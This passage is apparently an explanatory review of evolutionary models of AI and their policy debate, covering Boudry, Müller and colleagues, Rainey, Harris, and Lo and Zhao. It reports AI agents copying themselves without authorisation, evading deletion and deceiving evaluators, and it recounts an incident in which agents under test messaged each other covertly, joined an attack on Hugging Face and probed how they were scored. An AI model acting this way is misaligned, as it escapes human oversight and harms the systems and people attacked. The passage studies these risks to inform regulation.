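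Boudry reports that Müller and colleagues also argue that the comparison with animals is misleading. They say farmers breed animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't make them harder to control, whereas people will select AI systems for intelligence, and humans can control other species because humans are more intelligent. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape, but a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to send messages, spend money and run other programs.

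The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that when so many people copy and change AI systems, the process is more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of people bred without a central plan. He thinks that people's different preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. Even if he is right about the average system, the greatest danger could come from a few unusual ones.

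The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, adds that AI systems could pass on what they have learned and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might predict which ability it needs in order to spread, then find code that provides it.

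Boudry and Friederich draw a more reassuring conclusion from similar facts because they think borrowing and design make the process less Darwinian. Both sides have a point, since directed change makes AI systems less likely to evolve like wild animals but could also let harmful changes spread faster. It matters a great deal whether humans or AI systems direct the changes.

### Judging systems from the outside

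Boudry published a shorter version of his essay as a commentary in PNAS, saying that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures.

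Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. If its developer tests it on 1,000 tasks, they have a 9.5% chance of seeing the problem. With the 10% copying advantage in the earlier example, that is just enough to stop such models from spreading. If the model misbehaves only once in 100,000 tasks, the chance falls to 1%, and such models spread.

For a model to gain a 10% advantage from something it does once in 100,000 tasks, as in this example, each instance must be worth as much as 10,000 ordinary tasks. Stealing money might be worth that much, but flattering a user would not.

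In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people may have to judge AI systems mainly by their behaviour, but replies that breeders judged animals this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous animal, while a developer may release millions of copies of a misjudged model.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about whether AI systems already deceive people. They think deception combined with the ability to act would give AI systems power over humans, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks language models mostly imitate deceptive people in their training data. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he says a Darwinian explanation would require deceptiveness to be heritable and deceptive systems to spread faster than honest ones over many generations. He argues that the opposite has happened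 so far, because companies retrain models that appear to deceive. This is evidence against selection for deception that companies can detect, but we can learn little from it about deception they miss.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or without authorisation. They acknowledge that this ability didn't result from evolution. Lewontin's conditions for selection also require variation, so copying alone isn't enough. But a system that can already copy itself is one step closer to becoming feral.

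### Measurable thresholds

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose to check whether an AI system and its surroundings have five properties:

- The system can make copies of itself or start new agents.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
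- Something changes them, such as further training or the system's own editing.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or the ability to avoid detection.
- The system has access to its environment, for example through a browser or a cloud computing account.

They also want developers to keep lineage records showing where each system's prompts, memories and modifications came from. Systems would have to meet fixed conditions before release. For example, they couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and they would have to pass shutdown tests.

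These proposals would make the dispute easier to settle, but the five properties don't separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones. A shop might use an AI agent that browses the web, saves notes, improves its own instructions in response to customer ratings and starts extra copies on busy days. The agent would have all five properties, yet the shop could switch it off at any time. An assessment would also have to measure how reliably people can stop the copying. Rana and Singh's conditions for release partly cover this, but they don't specify how many shutdown tests a system must pass.

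### Which copies to count

All these arguments depend on what people mean by "an AI system". Several things can spread, and different traits help each of them.

| Unit | How it spreads | What helps it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | People copy the files or base new models on them | Good results at a low price |
| Prompt | People or programs reuse and rewrite it | High scores or profits |
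| Agent (a running copy with its own memory and tools) | People, or the agent itself, start more copies | Usefulness if people do the copying, avoiding deletion if agents do |
| Product line | A company releases new versions | Sales, a good reputation and legal approval |
| A person and an AI device together | Parents have children and pass on the device's contents | Whatever helps the family leave descendants |

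Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and deletes each one when it finishes its task, but one copy avoids deletion. This behavior won't spread unless the agent makes copies that inherit it. If the company finds out, it may withdraw the whole model, so a trait that helps one agent survive can end the use of the weights it runs on.

Similarly, weights can spread because the agents that run on them let themselves be deleted. In one sense such weights are "selfish", as genes are when they produce bodies that help copy them. Boudry and Friederich think this way of talking is misleading for domesticated species. It's simpler to say that people like cute dogs than to say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people by making the dogs cute.

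In Hendrycks's example of web browsers, the result depends on whether the unit of selection is the company or the code. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and now offers a browser built on the same underlying technology as its rival, Google's Chrome. Microsoft survived by adapting, but Internet Explorer's line of code ended, while the code behind Chrome spread into a competitor's product.

Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. Many AI products also combine several models that run only briefly. This makes it less likely that selection will produce a single agent that protects itself, at least while developers build AI systems this way. This argument is less reassuring about agents that run for months and keep their own memories.

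### People and devices as one unit

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) suggests that a person and an AI device could together become a unit of selection. Living things have merged this way before. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

Rainey argues that outside conditions can make separate organisms evolve as one unit, and describes an experiment that imposed such conditions on bacteria. Researchers put red and green bacteria, which were otherwise almost identical, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mix and used two samples from each to start 60 new wells. After 35 rounds, the populations were still mixed. When the researchers chose wells at random instead, the green cells took over every well because they grew slightly faster.

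A law or custom could do the same for people and AI, for example by giving every child a device with a copy of what a parent's AI had learned. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and would pass on both. Rainey thinks selection would tie the interests of people and their devices together and make each depend more on the other. He accepts that people also depend on tools such as hammers, but hammers can't learn from their owners and respond to them.

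This kind of selection wouldn't necessarily make AI selfish towards its owner, because the AI would spread only if the owner had children. But it might not make the owner happier either. An assistant that persuaded people to have a fourth child would spread faster than one that helped them enjoy life with two. Rainey is more worried that a government or religious group could serve its own goals by changing what the devices pass on.

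He expects people to become dependent on their devices quickly, but selection alone would be slow. At 25 years per human generation, a type of AI that gave families a 10% advantage would take about 2,400 years to spread from 1% to 99% of families. Learning could make people dependent much sooner. Companies also update many people's assistants at once, which makes the assistants more alike and leaves less variation between families for selection to act on.

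### The Hugging Face incident

Rana and Singh's letter appeared on 10 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In an August technical report, OpenAI said it had found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. They were being tested on their hacking ability at the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack.

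The incident shows that a developer can decide which models to make without fully controlling what they do. One reader who commented on *What Does AI Want?* went further and took it as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. But the incident isn't good evidence of selection for selfishness. Some agents joined the attack and others didn't, but selection would also require that those that joined left more copies and that the copies inherited the tendency to join. METR's main findings don't include evidence of either.

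Training incentives are a more likely explanation. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. In reinforcement learning, developers change a model's weights in ways that raise its score. If the scoring rewards success and doesn't penalise breaking the rules, a model may learn to break them, or to look for weaknesses in the scoring itself, even without a drive to survive.

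Training could also be called selection, because it keeps some changes to the weights and discards others. It selects for high scores, so the remedy is to change the scoring. If dangerous agents instead spread because customers prefer them, better scoring won't be enough, and regulators would have to change what customers can buy or what companies are liable for.

Researchers could test the first explanation by training two copies of the same model, penalising only one for unauthorised actions, and comparing them in a secure environment on tasks that neither could recognise as tests. If the penalised copy broke the rules much less often, training incentives would probably be an important cause. To test for selection among released models, researchers would need lineage records that show whether the models that broke rules had more descendants.

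OpenAI's training pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fit Boudry's account. So far, misbehaviour that people notice seems to have made models less likely to spread.

But a week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were involved. If feral agents could make altered copies of themselves every hour, a week would allow 168 generations. That is more than enough for a type with a 10% advantage to grow from 1% to 99% of the population.

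### What each side would forbid

The table gives simplified answers to the five questions.

| Question | Hendrycks | Boudry and Friederich | Müller and colleagues | Rainey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | AI agents and their designs | AI systems that people breed, unless they go feral | Any part of an AI system that spreads with changes | A person and an AI device |
| What does the environment reward? | Effectiveness and weak constraints | Usefulness and obedience, while people choose | Human criteria at first, then the ability to escape control | Whatever helps both to leave copies |
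| How fast is selection? | Many generations could pass in minutes | Fast or slow, as breeders decide | Alarmingly fast, because AI can inherit what it learns | Rapid, once people pass on their devices' contents |
| Where does it lead? | To selfish systems and a loss of human control | To docile systems, unless they go feral or people want aggressive ones | To AI that dominates or replaces humans, if control fails | To people and AI that depend on each other |
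| Is that good? | No | Mostly, while humans stay in control | No | Uncertain, because others could manipulate the devices |

Despite these differences, Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Hendrycks, who wants to keep AI systems under human control, would have an even stronger reason to support it. All of them expect blind selection to be dangerous, so they can agree on the ban even if they disagree about current AI companies.

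Once such agents escaped, they could be hard to remove. Suppose there are 1,000 feral agents, 10 of which are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 95% of the ordinary agents and 20% of the ones that hide. Only about 58 agents remain, but the share that hide has risen from 1% to 14%. After a second clean-up, that share is 72%. Müller and colleagues compare this to the way antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

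Boudry accepts the comparison but expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe. He points out that computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without causing a real disaster, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Well-behaved AI systems could also help hunt down feral ones. But most computer viruses don't evolve by themselves, so they are weak evidence about agents that would.

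The policies differ more before any such release. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep absolute, complete and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would seem to rule out publishing a model's weights, since anybody could then copy them. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would still allow people to share models that can't copy themselves.

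Müller and colleagues defend early regulation with the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when experts disagree and the worst outcome within the range of their opinions is the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act on that outcome.

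Boudry objects that precaution can also kill people. He blames exaggerated fears of nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He is willing to consider stricter rules for truly catastrophic risks, but wants to weigh them against the benefits people would lose. The Rio Declaration's reference to cost-effective measures seems to support him, because a government can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without comparing its costs and benefits.

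Suppose a strict rule on copying AI models costs $10 billion a year in lost benefits, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost $100 trillion. On a simple comparison, the rule is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. Boudry might think the real reduction is smaller than that. Müller and colleagues might think it is larger, or they might reject the comparison because they think nobody should gamble with the survival of society. Better evidence could settle a disagreement about the size of the reduction, but not one about whether to make the comparison at all.

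## What explicit models of AI evolution predict

Hendrycks argued without equations that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about the lack of a mathematical model in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and asked why Hendrycks, who put the chance of doom above 80%, had not built one.

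Cowen wanted any model to include two facts about people. They copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. They can also offer AI systems something like an employment contract and stop investing in systems that shirk. He thought a model with these features might reveal ways to avoid disaster.

Researchers have since built several models in which human choices affect which AI systems spread. These models rule out some sweeping claims by optimists and pessimists, but their predictions depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

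### AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree, because genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, while an AI system that designs its own successor may produce something very unlike itself. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. In this model, no line of programs ever returns to an earlier design.

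Humans don't control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power each program gets, and that allocation is the program's fitness. They might base it on scores in set tasks or on their own judgement, so the model includes Cowen's first fact.

Even so, fitness doesn't have to rise, because a program might design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is roughly the average growth factor of a program's descendants over many generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. A's line is twice as big as B's after one generation, but B's is bigger after three (3.4 to 3).

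Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Suppose 10% of the offspring of a program with a fitness of 2 are locked copies, and the rest have a fitness of 1. The locked copies double every generation, while the others only replace themselves. After ten more generations, the locked copies make up 99% of the population.

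A developer could approximate locking by continuing to run old models. But each program's fitness is fixed in the theory, whereas people's needs change, so a model worth running one year may be useless three years later.

High fitness doesn't guarantee that the programs are good for people. If a program's expected benefit is bounded and changes smoothly with its fitness, the population's average benefit approaches that of the fittest programs. If one bad program could do unlimited harm, high average fitness gives little assurance of safety. If fitness has no upper limit, average fitness can reach ever higher values while a large share of the programs remain worthless.

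Selection can also favour deception. Suppose people give a system up to 10 units of computing power for useful work and up to 3 more if it makes its work look better than it is. The best honest system gets 10, and an equally capable deceptive one gets 13. With that 30% advantage, the deceptive type would grow from 1% to 99% of the population in about 35 generations. Harris shows that selection under these conditions maximises both capability and deception. So people's power to choose the systems that please them, which Cowen found reassuring, isn't enough by itself to ensure that honest systems prevail.

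This result assumes that deception and capability are independent. If the effort of deceiving people reduced a system's useful work to 6 units, the system would get only 9, and selection would favour honesty.

Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by automated, objective tests, because systems can't gain by deceiving human judges if there are none. He accepts that systems could still exploit the tests. The simulated market that charged for tokens also applied an objective rule, and that market selected agents that gave wrong answers.

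The theory also leaves out communication between AI systems, alliances, and responses to what rivals or people do. In the theory, programs can't combine code from two lines of descent, although real engineers often borrow from rival systems.

### Rewarding tasks or conduct

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the same kind of selection favours opposite behaviour. Each copy of an agent must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Copies that choose the unrewarded action leave no successors, as in Lo and Zhao's model of three kinds of evolution.

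So the lineage that grows fastest in the long run again matches the environment, with 80% of its copies doing the task and 20% following the rule. Its copies earn a reward only 68% of the time on average, compared with 80% for a copy that always does the task. But in a test environment that never rewards good conduct, the lineage that always does the task grows fastest.

Agents can also lose what they learn from people if developers later train them only on tasks. Brennan and colleagues find that this loss takes longer if the agents have more experience of human judgements and remember it. Agents can't lose a built-in prohibition, but it can be harmful if it is mistaken.

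### Helping humans as insurance

Samuel Butler also suggested that machines might treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when this would be true. Their basic model works as follows:

1. A lineage consists of many AI instances that share a policy. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year.
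2. Each instance either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping humans, which counts as aligned behaviour, or spends everything on making more instances, which counts as self-directed.
3. In each generation there is a probability p of a failure that hits every instance at once, such as a flaw in shared weights or a loss of power.
4. After a failure, each instance can leave h<sub>A</sub> successors without human help, and h<sub>H</sub> more if humans restore it.
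5. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1 they always reward the right systems, and if it is 0.5 they might as well toss a coin.

Helping humans slows a lineage's growth in normal times but protects it when everything fails at once. Suppose p is 2%, c is 10%, humans make no mistakes, AI cannot restore itself, and each restored instance leaves one successor. The table compares five lineages over 50 generations with one failure. Sizes are relative to a lineage that never helps or suffers a failure.

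| Share of aligned behaviour | Size after 49 normal generations | Share restored | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.611 | 10% | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.372 | 20% | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.081 | 50% | 0.040 |
| 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.006 |

Selection favours the lineage that helps 20% of the time, even if that lineage doesn't understand insurance or care about people. But the help must bring the lineage something that its rivals don't get. If AI systems make humanity richer and humanity then supports all AI systems equally, the lineages that don't help gain just as much.

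In general, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>)/r

where r = 2s − 1, and a result below 0 or above 1 counts as 0 or 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get through human mistakes, and the third subtracts what AI can do for itself.

Selection therefore favours some aligned behaviour only if humans are accurate enough:

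s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

Equivalently, AI's ability to restore itself must be low enough compared with what humans provide:

h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub> < rp/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In Lo and Zhao's example, p is 2% and c is 10%. Once AI can restore itself about 20% as well as humans can, selection does not favour any aligned behaviour, however accurate humans are. Even when an AI lineage cannot restore itself at all, selection does not favour helping unless humans are more than 85.5% accurate.

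These results assume that the instances in a lineage act independently, but copies of the same model may well respond alike to the same situation. If all the instances do the same thing in each generation, the lineage can't spread the risk by having only some of them help. Lo and Zhao's formula for that case lowers the limit on self-restoration from 20% to about 0.6%.

Humans can also reward helpful systems in normal times. Let B be the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output. If rB is at least c, the reward offsets the cost of helping, and selection favours fully aligned behaviour even if AI can restore itself. At 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of about 11% is enough. This is close to what Cowen had in mind and is probably the paper's most hopeful result.

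### Why people might stop checking

Without such rewards, the incentive to help humans can disappear in several ways. Building their own backups may take AI lineages fewer resources than earning human help. A growing AI population may also have to share a limited amount of human help, so each instance gets less.

People may also stop checking which systems helped them. Checking takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the aligned AI that it encourages. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a heritable human habit and compare the growth rates of people with and without it:

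advantage of checking = κ × benefit of aligned AI − cost of checking

Here κ is the fraction of the benefit that only people who check receive. If κ is zero, people who don't check get the whole benefit without the burden of checking, and checking dies out. Even if κ is large, checking can die out if too few people do it, because selection then doesn't favour any aligned behaviour and there is no benefit to receive. With the values above and no self-restoration, at least 71% of people must check, and check perfectly, before selection favours helping them.

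Inheritance would make this decline very slow. If checking lowers people's growth rate by 0.05 per human generation, the share who check takes about 88 generations, or 2,200 years, to fall from 90% to 10%. Learning could make it much faster, as Lo and Zhao found when they compared evolutionary speeds. In *Trust or Check?*, for example, users copy the habits of more successful users. In practice, a few companies and governments may decide which systems to restore after a major failure, and a law could require them to check.

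### When some alignment isn't enough

Aligned behaviour can persist and still be too rare to save humanity. In the model, aligned behaviour increases human population growth and self-directed behaviour reduces it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If that influence has no limit, and AI can outgrow humans without their help, the human population survives only if

aligned share > harm / (benefit + harm)

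where the harm comes from one self-directed action and the benefit from one aligned action. If they are equal, more than half of AI behaviour must be aligned. Without rewards in normal times, selection favours a share of at most p/c, or 20% in the example. Humans could then survive only if an aligned action did more than four times as much good as a self-directed one did harm.

Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, however, AI can't drive humanity to extinction if it can't restore itself at all. A shrinking human population can restore fewer AI systems, which limits the damage those systems can do.

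Luck can also decide the result. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI systems, which gave AI more reason to help. Lo and Zhao show two runs that started identically. In one, five failures in the first human generation kept AI rare while the human population grew, and aligned behaviour became common enough to sustain that population. In the other, there was only one failure, AI became abundant too soon, and humans declined. Humans succeeded within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

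Lo and Zhao also find that when humans judge AI systems imperfectly, very harsh penalties can favour systems that only look aligned or that escape human control.

### Opposed policies from the same equations

The table applies the model to four cases, all with a 2% risk of failure and a 10% cost of helping.

| Human accuracy | AI's self-restoration, compared with human help | Reward in normal times | Aligned share | Advice |
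|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 14.6% | Better checks help |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Improve checks until they are more than 85.5% accurate |
| 100% | 25% | 0 | 0 | Limit AI's ability to restore itself, or pay for help |
| 95% | 25% | 12% | 100% | Keep paying |

Two advisers could therefore both use the model correctly, yet one could urge a government to spend more on audits while the other said that better audits would achieve nothing.

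They could also disagree about reliable data centres. In the first case, cutting the risk of failure from 2% to 1% lowers the aligned share from 14.6% to 4.5%, because AI systems need less insurance. In the last case, the same improvement does not lower the share, because the rewards are enough without the insurance.

The model can also support either faster or slower AI development. Slower cycles of training and release are better if humans lose control over which AI systems spread and then help all of them equally. If aligned behaviour reduces a system's spread by 5% in each AI generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its original value after 50 AI generations, but only to 28% after 25. But while humans are still in control, they need people who can manage without AI, and in the model such people remain common only if AI fails often enough. With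 a failure risk of 0.2% in each AI generation and Lo and Zhao's other illustrative values, this requires at least 64 AI generations per human generation, which favours faster cycles. A government could avoid this conflict by paying people to maintain the skills they need to manage without AI.

Another model, in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), implies that too little governance can allow domination or collapse, while too much can suppress development. Supporters and opponents of a new law could both accept this model, with supporters citing the first risk and opponents the second.

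Harris also seems to give the opposite advice to Lo and Zhao about human judgement. Harris would rely on it less because it rewards deception, whereas Lo and Zhao want institutions that can recognise and reward systems that really help. The two proposals are compatible if automated tests identify those systems better than people do. Researchers could check this by having people and automated tests assess the same systems with known faults.

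### Theorems and forecasts

Harris proves conditional results, and so do Lo and Zhao. Their conclusions follow if certain assumptions hold, but a forecast also needs evidence that those assumptions are true and that the numbers are about right. Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts.

Lo and Zhao also tested how much their results depended on the values they chose. They drew 400,000 random combinations of values, with no rewards in normal times and no self-restoration, and found enough aligned behaviour for human survival in 2.4% of them. Relaxing any one of four ranges of values raised this share to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and relaxing all four raised it to 99.7%. With the original ranges and a reward of 20%, the share was 36.4%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so none of these figures is the probability that humanity will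 survive.

Lo and Zhao also acknowledge that real AI systems may coordinate, face different risks from one another, or anticipate what humans will reward, that companies and governments influence selection in ways the model leaves out, and that its treatment of human population growth is very simple. When they study how the human and AI populations evolve together, they generally assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, the typical adjustment took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations, and developers would surely redesign their systems many times before then.

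Even so, the models are an improvement on purely verbal arguments. They show that neither competition nor dependence on humans is enough to settle how AI will behave. They also identify some quantities that researchers could start measuring now:

- Release dates show how long a cycle of training and deployment takes. Lo and Zhao put the number of cycles per human generation at between 25 and 120.
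- Evaluators could judge AI systems whose behaviour researchers already know. If they are right 95% of the time, and institutions act on their verdicts 95% of the time, the overall accuracy is 90.5%.
- Developers could shut down an isolated test system and compare how much of it AI agents restore with and without human help.
- Companies could compare the income of two otherwise identical agents, only one of which spends resources on helping people, to estimate the cost of aligned behaviour.

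The risk of a shared failure is harder to estimate, because there is no record of the kind of failure in the model. The risk also depends on how long a cycle lasts, since a shorter cycle leaves less time for something to go wrong. We would learn little from even 20 cycles without such a failure, because with a 2% risk per cycle, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing none.
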